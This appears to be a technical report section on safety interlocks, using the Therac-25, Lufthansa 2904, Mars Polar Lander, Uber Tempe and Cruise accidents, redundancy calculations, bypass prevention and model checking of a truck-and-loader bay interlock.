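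AECL and the French company CGR had jointly built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines that could run without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, and the original hardware interlocks stayed in place. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the machine spread its electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the outset, decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, and left more of the protection to software. Some of that software came from the two earlier machines.

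In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She was experienced, and she quickly corrected the entry and started the treatment. Her speed mattered because the program had already used the first entry to choose the beam's settings and had started to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds. A separate part of the program moved a turntable to the position for the new mode. The beam and the turntable could therefore be set for different modes, and Leveson and Turner found no sign of any check that compared them.

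The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The display also showed a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam came on again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against the 180 prescribed. The patient died five months later. In April the same sequence killed a second patient at the hospital. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault.

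The Therac-25 had something that worked like a trip, but it took about 0.3 seconds to shut off the beam, which was too long. It then allowed the operator to restart with one keystroke. The operator's only evidence was a falsely low dose reading, because the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. The machine also had an interlock system to cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but the computer monitored this system and determined whether to block, pause or suspend the treatment.

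The best evidence for what the missing hardware would have done comes from a Therac-20 used to train students at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the centre, found that certain ways of editing the entries triggered the same software error and caused the failures. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

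This is close to a natural experiment, because two machines had the same error and only one had the old circuits. The comparison covers only the Tyler error, though. A different software defect caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and nobody investigated the first accident thoroughly.

The Therac-20's software was tolerable only because hardware circuits caught its mistakes, and there is no sign that anyone had written this down. The blown fuses were evidence of the dependence, but they seemed to be signs of an unreliable machine. When AECL reused the code without the circuits, no one could tell from the code that it needed them. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how AECL developed the software, so a programmer may have understood the dependence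 and not told anyone.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could have exposed the gap. It used a fault tree, but AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. AECL assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. Because it had excluded software errors, it could consider only broken hardware and random disturbances as reasons the computer might choose the wrong settings.

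The repairs put interlocks back. The FDA, the American regulator, required hardware to confirm the turntable's position before the beam came on. A consultant to another hospital had recommended a position sensor for the turntable in September 1985, 16 months before the second Yakima overdose. AECL also added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high, whereas the old shutdown had let through 0.3 seconds of pulses. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, two more functions also received interlocks independent of the computer. Inspectors had found no faulty paths in the code for these functions, but the code was so complex that they could not be confident there were none.

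Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. This is good advice, but the circuits protected the Chicago patients mainly because they did not rely on the program they were guarding. A hardware interlock that can act only when the same program enables it gives little of this protection. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

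### What makes an interlock explicit

An implicit interlock protects people without appearing as an interlock in any drawing or record. The Therac-20's circuits were easy to see, but the software's dependence on them was implicit. The bay could contain something similar. Suppose a worker used to lay a steel plate by hand across the gap between dock and trailer. The loader could not cross without the plate, and nobody would lay it in front of a moving truck, so the plate acted as a permissive, although the drawings showed it only as a ramp. If the warehouse then fits a powered plate that comes down when the "truck parked" message arrives, a wrong position estimate can let the loader cross before the truck is parked. The engineer who made the change will think it only made the ramp faster.

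Unlike the steel plate, an explicit interlock has its own box on the input/output diagram, a row in a cause-and-effect table, an owner and a test.

Drawing the interlock as its own box shows what it depends on and what depends on it. If engineers put the interlock inside the box for the bay controller, the diagram doesn't show whether it would still work if that controller had a fault. If AECL had drawn the Therac-20's protective circuits as a box between the computer and the beam, removing that box from the Therac-25's diagram would have left a visible gap, though someone would still have had to ask what used to be there.

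A cause-and-effect table lists conditions in its rows and protective actions in its columns, with a mark wherever a condition triggers an action, which the diagram's square table does not show. The international standard *Cause and effect matrix* (IEC, 2018) sets the minimum content for these tables so that engineers from different disciplines can exchange them. IEC notes that the tables can document how equipment reacts to faults and serve as a reference for safety checks. The standard does not cover converting a table into program code, nor does it cover complex or sequential logic. The exclusion of sequential logic matters for forced sequences because a plain grid of marks does not record what happened earlier.

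The owner is a named person or post that must agree before anyone changes or removes the interlock. A component without an owner tends to disappear in a redesign, particularly when it costs money and seems never to do anything.

The test defines how to show that the interlock works and what result counts as a pass. HSE asks for end-to-end tests under the conditions in which the protection would have to act. NIOSH adds that testing should show whether the interlock disrupts production enough that people will try to defeat it. HSE also wants protective systems to indicate each time they have acted. In Chicago, a log of these actions would have been much harder to ignore than a box of blown fuses. It might have recorded "protective circuit blocked the beam" up to three times a week.

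### The interlock for the truck and the loader

The bay needs two rules. The loader may enter the trailer only if the truck's parking brake is on and a dock switch, independent of the truck, shows that the truck has docked. The truck may move only if the loader is out of the trailer. The dock switch cannot sense the brake, so the brake needs its own sensor and a new link to the interlock. The record for each rule might look like this.

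| | Loader interlock | Truck interlock |
|---|---|---|
| **Senses** | A switch that the docked trailer presses, and a sensor on the parking brake | A switch that the loader holds down in its parking place |
| **Logic** | Truck docked and brake on | Loader in its parking place |
| **Blocks** | The loader's drive into the trailer | Power to the truck's motor, and release of its brake |
| **On failure** | The loader stays out, or stops if it is inside | The truck stays still |
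| **Owner** | The warehouse's safety engineer | The warehouse's safety engineer, jointly with the truck's maker |
| **Test** | Remove each condition in turn, command entry, and check that the loader does not move | Take the loader out of its parking place, command departure, and check that the truck does not move |

The cause-and-effect table then shows what each lost condition does.

| Cause | Keep the loader out | Stop a loader that is inside | Hold the truck |
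|---|---|---|---|
| Dock switch open | X | X | – |
| Parking brake not confirmed on | X | X | – |
| Loader not confirmed out | – | – | X |
| Interlock loses power or a signal | X | X | X |

The middle column is a trip that makes the loader stop and wait for someone to check the gap, instead of accelerating backwards to leave as in the loop described earlier. A hard stop could still push the trailer, so the loader has to slow down gently. A loader caught halfway across the gap has no good option, which is a reason to check both conditions just before it crosses.

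Each rule is reasonable, but together they allow an unsafe case. When the truck is docked with its brake on and the loader is in its parking place, both rules are satisfied, so the loader may enter and the truck may leave. If both start in the same second, neither interlock blocks them. The trip would act once the brake came off, and by then the loader might be over the gap.

The interlock closes this gap through mutual exclusion. It records which machine has the turn and allows only that machine to move. The turn can change only while the truck is docked with its brake on and the loader is in its parking place. This adds two rows to the table: "truck's turn" keeps the loader out, and "loader's turn" keeps the truck still. After a power cut, neither machine should have the turn until a person has looked at the bay and assigned it.

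A truck on a public road can't get permission from a warehouse each time it moves, so it also needs a docking mode in which these rules apply. It should enter that mode before it starts to reverse and leave it only when it has the turn and is clear of the dock. If the permission is sent by radio and a steel door blocks the signal, the truck stays where it is.

Protecting people requires a further rule. After an emergency stop in the bay, the truck may reverse again only when the person detector reports a clear bay and someone who can see the ground behind the truck has pressed a reset button. Rescuers also need a way to release the brake by hand if the truck has pinned someone. That release bypasses the truck interlock, so it belongs in the same record, with its own owner and test.

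## How interlocks fail

The dock switch in the bay's interlock is meant to detect whether the truck has docked, but it closes when anything presses on it, so a fallen pallet could close it too. Every interlock has some gap like this between the condition its designers care about and the one its sensors measure. Because of this gap, an interlock can block an urgently needed action or allow a dangerous one even when every part of it works.

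### Lufthansa 2904: the evidence came too late

An airliner has three ways of slowing down after it lands. Spoilers, panels on top of the wings, rise and destroy the lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct air from the engines forwards. The wheel brakes work as they do in a car. Deploying the reversers or fully raising the spoilers in flight can make an aircraft crash, so the Airbus A320 had permissives that prevented both until the aircraft was on the ground.

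No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft is on the ground. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing the shock absorbers took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. For the reversers, only the shock absorber condition applied.

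On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Earlier crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, although by then they had a strong tailwind too. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left leg did not register the landing until nine seconds later, 755 metres further on, and until then the spoilers and reversers stayed shut. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel rotation, began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one of the 64 passengers died.

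The interlock required a condition that the spoilers would have helped to bring about by reducing lift. Until the aircraft slowed to 136 knots, the wings carried too much of its weight for the left shock absorber to compress. On an input/output diagram, this is a loop in which the spoilers affect lift, lift affects the load on the legs, and the load affects the spoilers through the interlock. In a firm landing on both legs, the loop starts at once and goes unnoticed.

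Without the delay, the aircraft would probably have stopped on the runway, but only barely. When the right leg touched down, the aircraft was moving at 170 knots, or about 87 metres per second, with 2,030 metres of runway ahead. Once everything was working, it slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, it needed about 1,800 metres to stop from its touchdown speed. It would have covered most or all of the other 200 metres or so while the spoilers and reversers were opening.

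The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. But the Commission also listed the design of the braking systems as a factor. It noted that the crew could not override the lock-out in an emergency, and asked the manufacturer to study whether they should be able to.

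An override would have helped that day, because the pilots thought both legs were down and wanted to brake. But it would also remove the protection from a crew who wrongly thought they had landed. Another option is to open the spoilers in stages. A light load on both legs could allow them to open partway, which would press the aircraft down and produce the load needed to open them fully. If the first reading was wrong, partly open spoilers would do less harm than fully open ones.

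### Mars Polar Lander: the evidence came too early

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to stop its descent engines as soon as it reached the ground, because continued firing could tip it over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown and trigger the shutdown, an arrangement called a trip in this report.

The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. The engineers knew about this, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, and the software was supposed to ignore the signal. The software started using the sensors only when the lander was 40 metres up, long after the legs had unfolded.

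The lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. In the most likely explanation, the false signal lasted for two consecutive readings, which was enough for the software to record a touchdown. The software kept this record but did not use it until the lander reached 40 metres, when it shut down the engines. The lander would then have fallen and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, found "compelling evidence" for this sequence. The board had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes, such as a landing site too rough to survive.

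Ignoring a sensor until 40 metres can mean not acting on its readings or not storing them. The code did not act on the readings before then, but it did store them. The requirement did not make clear which was meant because, according to Dr. Dobb's, it did not specifically describe the false signals. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) likewise found no requirement to clear false signals before the software used the sensors.

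Testing could have exposed the omission. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to such brief signals. Engineers ran a full test of the legs unfolding but did not repeat it after correcting the wiring. NASA advises rerunning a test after any such correction unless there is a clear reason not to.

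The logic needs only a small fix. When the software starts to use the sensors, it should delete any stored signal and then accept only a signal that is present now. It could also have compared the signal with the altitude. The software was already using an altitude estimate of 40 metres to decide when to switch on the touchdown logic, so it could have rejected a touchdown signal at that height as false.

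The A320 and the lander both had interlocks that depended on detecting touchdown. The A320's required strong evidence, which came nine seconds late. The lander's required only a signal that lasted for two readings, so it probably acted too soon. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the lander had required a longer signal, its engines would have run for longer on the ground. If a much lighter load had released the A320's reversers, a bounce might have released them too. A second kind of evidence, such as altitude, can reduce both errors at once.

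### Uber in Tempe: one brake switched off, another held back

The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's driving system was on. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that both companies gave the same two reasons for making the systems mutually exclusive. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

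Uber's own system also held back hard braking. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in deceleration. It then did the following:

1. It suppressed braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator took over. It gave the operator no alert at this point.
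2. If the danger remained after that second, it calculated whether the hardest braking it was allowed to use could still prevent the collision.
3. If so, it braked that hard. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Uber added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The third step, braking gently once a collision had become unavoidable, is harder to defend because hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

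At about 10 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car approached at about 44 miles per hour. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began the one-second suppression. The alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

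The operator in the driving seat was supposed to prevent the collision, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An input/output diagram of the car that night would show her as the only component that could have braked hard in that last second, with no link to alert her that the software had suppressed its own braking. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had cut the crew to one.

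Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the manufacturer, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than the 43 miles per hour for which Volvo designed its pedestrian braking. But even much weaker braking would have been an improvement, since the actual car had hardly slowed.

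Engineers could have dealt with both reasons for switching the Volvo system off. One of the radars could have used another frequency, and the brake could have had a rule for arbitrating between the two demands, such as applying the harder one. If a team has to disable a protective function during testing, that is a bypass and needs its own record. The bypass also needs an owner and a substitute that works without the disabled function, though one person watching an uneventful road for hours is a weak one.

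After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the record of an object's movement when the object's classification changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only soften the impact. The company also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is encouraging but weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers had studied this case more closely than any other.

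### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. A car that stays in a traffic lane after a crash blocks other vehicles, including ambulances, and may be hit. Cruise's software therefore made the car pull over out of traffic after many collisions, but after others the car stopped and stayed where it was (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on its body the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed.

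On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

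Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which traced this second movement to an error about where the impact had occurred. The software located an impact using the last position it had recorded for the object. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car and so low that the lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, and the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

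A second error, in the digital map, was also necessary. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over any further, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but after the impact the software neither classified nor tracked them.

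The car stopped dragging the woman only because her body was holding back one of its rear wheels. Software that monitored the car for malfunctions detected that the wheel was turning out of step with the others and stopped the car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the car might otherwise have kept moving for up to 100 feet.

The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk, and that the risk need not be minimal. A damaged car is usually safer at the roadside than in the middle of a lane. But with a person under the wheels, the only safe option was to stay still, and the software had no input that could distinguish the two situations.

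Cruise updated the collision detection and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. Koopman proposes a more general fix. He argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian, had probably hit her and had then lost track of her. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then.

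Koopman's proposal amounts to a permissive on moving after a collision. Unlike better detection, it does not depend on the software locating the impact correctly. Some cars would stand in traffic until somebody had looked at the pictures, and San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. Collisions with pedestrians are rare enough for this to be a minor drawback.

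Such collisions may be less rare than Cruise estimated. In its recall report, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles when this one occurred. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one by then would have been about 40%. At one in 100 million, it would have been about 5%. One accident can't settle the rate, but this one fits a rate near one in 10 million better.

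### Two channels and what they share

A common response to an unreliable interlock is to add a second channel. A channel is a complete path from a sensor, through the logic, to whatever stops the machine. Suppose either of two channels can stop the machine by itself, and each fails on 1% of demands (occasions when the interlock has to act). If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, or one in 10,000.

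Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, which disables both at once. The other nine tenths remain independent. The probability that both fail is then

(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081,

or about 0.11%, one demand in 925. The second term, for the shared causes, is about 12 times as large as the first. Engineers call the shared fraction beta, and the table shows how strongly the result depends on it.

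| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail on | About one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 925 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 200 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 |

Adding a third identical channel helps very little if the shared causes disable it too, because the probability that all three fail is 0.009³ + 0.001, which is still 0.10%. Removing half of the shared causes would help far more, lowering the probability that two channels both fail to about 0.06%. The weakness of the calculation is the assumption that a tenth of failures have shared causes. Failures that disable two channels together are rare, so a team seldom has enough of them to measure this share and has to estimate it from how similar the channels are and what they have in common.

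In the bay, two dock switches of the same model, mounted side by side on one power supply, would share many causes of failure. Ice could jam both, a forklift could bend their bracket, or a technician could set both wrongly. A switch and a laser that measures the distance to the trailer, on separate supplies, would share fewer causes, though a flood or an error in the program that reads both could still affect them together.

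The calculation covers channels that fail to detect what their designers specified, but not errors in the specification itself. At Warsaw the shock-absorber switches correctly indicated that the left leg was not compressed, and a duplicate set would have given the same reading. Mars Polar Lander had three sensors, but all of its legs unfolded during the same descent, so each sensor was exposed to the same kind of jolt. The comparison of two sensors on the 737 MAX has the same limit. When the mistake is about which condition to sense, identical channels have a shared fraction of 100%, so a second channel provides no extra protection.

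Adding a sensor that measures something different can help in situations where a duplicate sensor can't. For the A320's spoilers, fast-turning wheels could substitute for compressed shock absorbers. But the wheel-speed condition also required both landing gear legs, so a landing on one leg defeated both measurements. The runway was also wet, and the Main Commission found that the tyres had probably been aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water) from the beginning, which can keep wheels from spinning up. A team should therefore check each pair of channels for any single situation that would make both give misleading signals, as well as any single fault that would disable both.

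### False stops

Adding a second channel that can stop the machine on its own also increases the number of false stops. Suppose each channel wrongly stops the loader on 1% of deliveries, and the bay handles 100 deliveries a week. One channel would cause one false stop a week, and two would cause nearly two, because either can stop the loader.

The team could require both channels to agree before the loader stops. That would nearly eliminate false stops, but a failure of either channel would prevent a necessary stop. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that all failures are independent and every channel has a 1% error rate in each direction.

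| Arrangement | Fails to stop when it should | Stops when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three channels with a majority vote do well in both columns, so designers use them where a false stop is expensive or dangerous. They cost more to buy and test, and they are just as exposed to common-cause failures. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the 0.03% in the first column rises to about 0.12%.

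On a road, a false stop can cause an accident. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The list doesn't show how many of these collisions followed needless braking, and drivers rear-end ordinary cars too. Unexpected braking was a documented problem in Cruise's cars. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, investigated it and closed the case after Cruise had recalled the software and updated it to reduce such braking.

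Uber's engineers did not trust their detector to brake the car hard without causing false stops, so they suppressed hard braking for one second. A detector that raised fewer false alarms would not have needed the delay, but building one takes much longer than adding a timer. The car could also have braked moderately during that second and alerted the operator at once, which would have done little harm if the alarm was false.

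### Bypassing

People who work with a machine that keeps stopping for no reason learn to ignore the stops. The Therac-25's operators had learned to press one key and carry on. People may then bypass the interlock to prevent the stops altogether. On a machine guard, this often takes a few seconds, because a magnet taped over a magnetic switch, or a spare key left in a key-operated one, makes an open guard register as closed.

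People often defeat protective devices. A 2006 study by HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that about 37% of those on metalworking machines had been defeated, either permanently or some of the time. The study used questionnaires, so the figure depends on what respondents knew and were willing to admit. It also covers only one industry in one country 20 years ago, and doesn't include robots or driverless trucks. Even if the true share was half as large, a designer cannot safely assume that a guard switch will stay as installed.

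People usually bypass interlocks to get their work done. For example, a technician may need to watch a cutting tool with the guard open, or clear a jam 20 times in a shift, on a machine that has no permitted way to do so. Telling technicians to follow the rules doesn't remove this reason for the bypass.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocking devices on machine guards, requires designers to consider whether people will have a reason to defeat the interlock, and to remove or reduce that reason where they can, for example by providing a safe operating mode for the task. If a motive remains, the designer has to make defeat harder. The designer can put the switch out of reach or behind another part, attach it with fasteners that ordinary tools can't undo, or code its actuator (the part on the guard that operates the switch) so that a spare doesn't work. The control system can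 also check whether the switch's signals make sense. The European Union's Machinery Regulation likewise requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass.

Making an interlock harder to defeat works only up to a point if people still have a reason to defeat it, because maintenance workers are good at taking machines apart. It may also push them towards cruder methods, such as rewiring the cabinet, which are harder to notice and reverse.

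Workers could easily end up bypassing the bay's dock switch too. When the heavy loader drives into the trailer, the trailer sinks and its rear edge shifts by a centimetre or two. If the switch opens for an instant, the interlock trips and stops the loader, and someone has to walk over, check the gap and reset it. After the third stop in one night, a worker clamps the switch down. Deliveries then run smoothly, but the interlock registers a docked trailer even when the dock is empty.

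The team should start with the false stops. A switch with a longer travel would stay closed while the trailer sinks. A short delay before the trip would also work, but the gap would grow further before the loader begins to stop. If the truck is creeping away at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds two centimetres. The team should also log every stop and its cause, so that the warehouse's safety engineer learns about three needless stops in one night before the worker looks for a clamp to hold the switch closed.

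The logic can detect a clamped dock switch because a working one opens when a truck leaves and closes when the next one arrives. If the interlock accepts a closed switch only after registering it open since the last delivery, a clamped switch will keep the loader out when the next truck docks. The same rule catches a switch that has jammed or frozen shut, and it keeps the interlock from acting on a stale signal like the one that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander.

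## Proving that interlock logic is correct

The rule that detects a clamped dock switch works only if the interlock keeps a record of the switch opening between deliveries. If the power fails just after a truck has docked, the interlock may lose that record, and the loader will stay out even though the truck is in place. A test would reveal this only if someone thought to cut the power at that moment, whereas a proof covers every order of events that its model allows.

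A proof that interlock logic is correct shows that a stated property holds in every state the system can reach, provided that the components behave as the model describes and the surroundings do only what the model allows.

### Components as state machines

A proof needs more than the input/output diagram, because it depends on what each component does with its inputs. Chen and Motet, who modelled the batch reactor's computer, describe a component as an input/output automaton. It consists of:

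- a set of states, Q, with at least one start state;
- three separate sets of actions: inputs, outputs and internal actions, which together form Σ;
- a set of transitions, δ ⊆ Q × Σ × Q. The transition (q, a, q′) means that action a can take the component from state q to state q′.

Every state must have a transition for every input. The designer therefore has to decide what the loader does if permission to enter arrives when it is already inside, which is close to what Kletz advised for the reactor's computer. *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) uses a variant, the interface automaton, that drops this requirement and treats some inputs as illegal in some states. Combining two components then keeps only the states from which the surroundings can still prevent an illegal input. Interface automata suit a loader whose manual doesn't cover every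 case.

To combine components, the engineer matches outputs to inputs of the same name. When one component sends "permission to enter", the component with that input takes its own step at the same moment, and the others don't change state. Two components may not share an output, so the truck's route planner and emergency braking need separate names for their braking commands. The team therefore has to model the arbitration as another component that turns the two commands into one.

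The interlock must satisfy a safety property, that nothing forbidden ever happens, and a progress property, that permitted work can still proceed. The progress property is needed because an interlock that never lets anything move would satisfy the safety property.

### Sixteen states

In a simplified model of the loading bay, the truck is moving or parked, and the loader is inside the trailer or outside. Two permits, one for each machine, do the work of the "turn" in the earlier interlock table. The interlock either has or has not granted each of them. Four yes-or-no facts give 2⁴ = 16 states. The rules are:

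1. The truck starts only with its permit, and returns the permit only after it has parked.
2. The loader enters only with its permit, and returns the permit only after it has left the trailer.
3. The interlock grants a permit only when neither machine has one.

The forbidden states are the four in which the truck is moving with the loader inside. We can check that the rules exclude them by starting with the truck parked, the loader outside and no permits granted, and following every possible step. The interlock can only grant the truck's permit, after which the truck can only start, park and return the permit, or grant the loader's permit, after which the loader can only enter, leave and return it.

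| | No permit | Truck's permit only | Loader's permit only | Both permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truck parked, loader outside** | reachable | reachable | reachable | – |
| **Truck moving, loader outside** | – | reachable | – | – |
| **Truck parked, loader inside** | – | – | reachable | – |
| **Truck moving, loader inside** | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

None of the five states the system can reach is forbidden. The rules also exclude the seven states marked with a dash, although these are not accidents in themselves. From each reachable state, the bay can return to the start and grant either permit again, so work can still proceed.

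### One lost message

The table assumes that the interlock and the machine always have the same record of a permit. If the permit travels by radio, the interlock's record of granting it can differ from the machine's record of receiving it. Modelling both records for both permits raises the number of states to 2⁶ = 64.

Suppose the interlock grants the loader a permit, but the radio link loses the message. The loader stays outside and waits for a permit. The truck also waits, because the interlock grants nothing while the loader's permit is out. The loader can't return a permit it never received, so both machines wait forever, which is called a deadlock. The same thing happens if the link loses the loader's message returning its permit.

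If the permits in the 16-state table are the ones the machines hold, a deadlocked bay looks the same as an idle one. In both cases, the truck is parked, the loader is outside and neither machine has a permit. The deadlocked bay still satisfies the safety property, so a team that checked only that property would approve the design.

A repair that resends the permit until the loader acknowledges it can break the safety property. A delayed copy may arrive after the loader has finished and the truck has started to leave, and the loader would then drive into a moving trailer. Numbering the permits solves this if the loader ignores any number it has already used. Letting the interlock cancel a permit after a minute without a message from the loader would be worse, because the loader may still be inside the trailer.

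Even the numbered version guarantees progress only if some copy eventually gets through. Engineers call this a fairness assumption. It excludes runs in which an event that keeps being possible, such as a successful delivery, never happens. *A case in point: verification and testing of a EULYNX interface* reports the same issue in a European standard for railway equipment, where counterexamples showed that some requirements for the interface to a set of points did not hold without specific fairness assumptions. Whether such an assumption is reasonable depends on the radio link, so a team has to measure the link to find out.

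### Checking every reachable state

Model checking automates the search that produced the table. In its simplest form, the program works as follows:

1. It puts the start states on a list.
2. It takes a state from the list and works out every state that can follow it.
3. It adds the new ones to the list and skips those it has already examined.
4. It stops when it finds a forbidden state or when the list is empty.

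If the program empties the list without finding a forbidden state, the safety property holds in the whole model. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state. Checking for progress requires a further search for states or endless cycles in which the work never gets done. For the bay with a radio link, the counterexample would have two steps, in which the interlock grants the loader's permit and the link then loses the message.

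A counterexample shows one way a design can fail, but not necessarily what is wrong with it. *Why does it fail?* (2026) addresses how to explain failed verifications, using a fragment of a small railway interlocking as its example.

The main obstacle is the number of states, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. Macedo and colleagues put it on the order of 10⁵¹ for a fairly simple railway network. A program that examined a billion states a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to check them all. Practical model checkers handle states in large groups, which helps a great deal but is not always enough. Macedo and colleagues therefore favour splitting a network into parts and verifying each separately.

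### Computing an interlock from a model

A team can compute an interlock instead of writing one and then checking it. Supervisory control theory, which the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, starts from a model of the machines, called the plant, and a statement of what they must not do. It divides events into controllable ones, which the interlock can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. The computed interlock, called a supervisor, disables controllable events when necessary. As *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains, the supervisor should be nonblocking, meaning that the system can get from every reachable state to a "marked" state, which the designer has chosen to represent finished work. It should also be maximally permissive, forbidding only what it must.

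The computation removes bad states until nothing changes, a procedure that *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) summarises. Without the rules about when to grant and return permits, the bay's interlock may grant or withdraw either permit at any time. A machine still needs its permit to start or enter, but the interlock cannot otherwise control when it moves.

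1. Remove the four forbidden states, which leaves 12.
2. Remove every state from which a machine's own movement leads to a removed state. There are four: the truck moving while the loader has a permit, and the loader inside while the truck has one, each with or without the other permit. This leaves eight.
3. Repeat. With both machines at rest and both permits granted, the truck could start and reach a state that step 2 removed, so this state goes too. Seven are left.
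4. Repeat again. Nothing changes, and the bay can return to its idle state from all seven, so the computation ends.

The handwritten rules reached only five of these seven states. In the other two, the truck is still moving or the loader is still inside after losing its permit. The computed interlock may withdraw a permit early, as long as it grants no other permit until the truck has parked or the loader has left. This is useful because a trip may need to withdraw the loader's permit while the loader is inside. But the result assumes that a withdrawal takes effect at once and that the interlock always knows where both machines are. Over a slow radio link, the truck could start just after the interlock had withdrawn its permit and granted the loader's.

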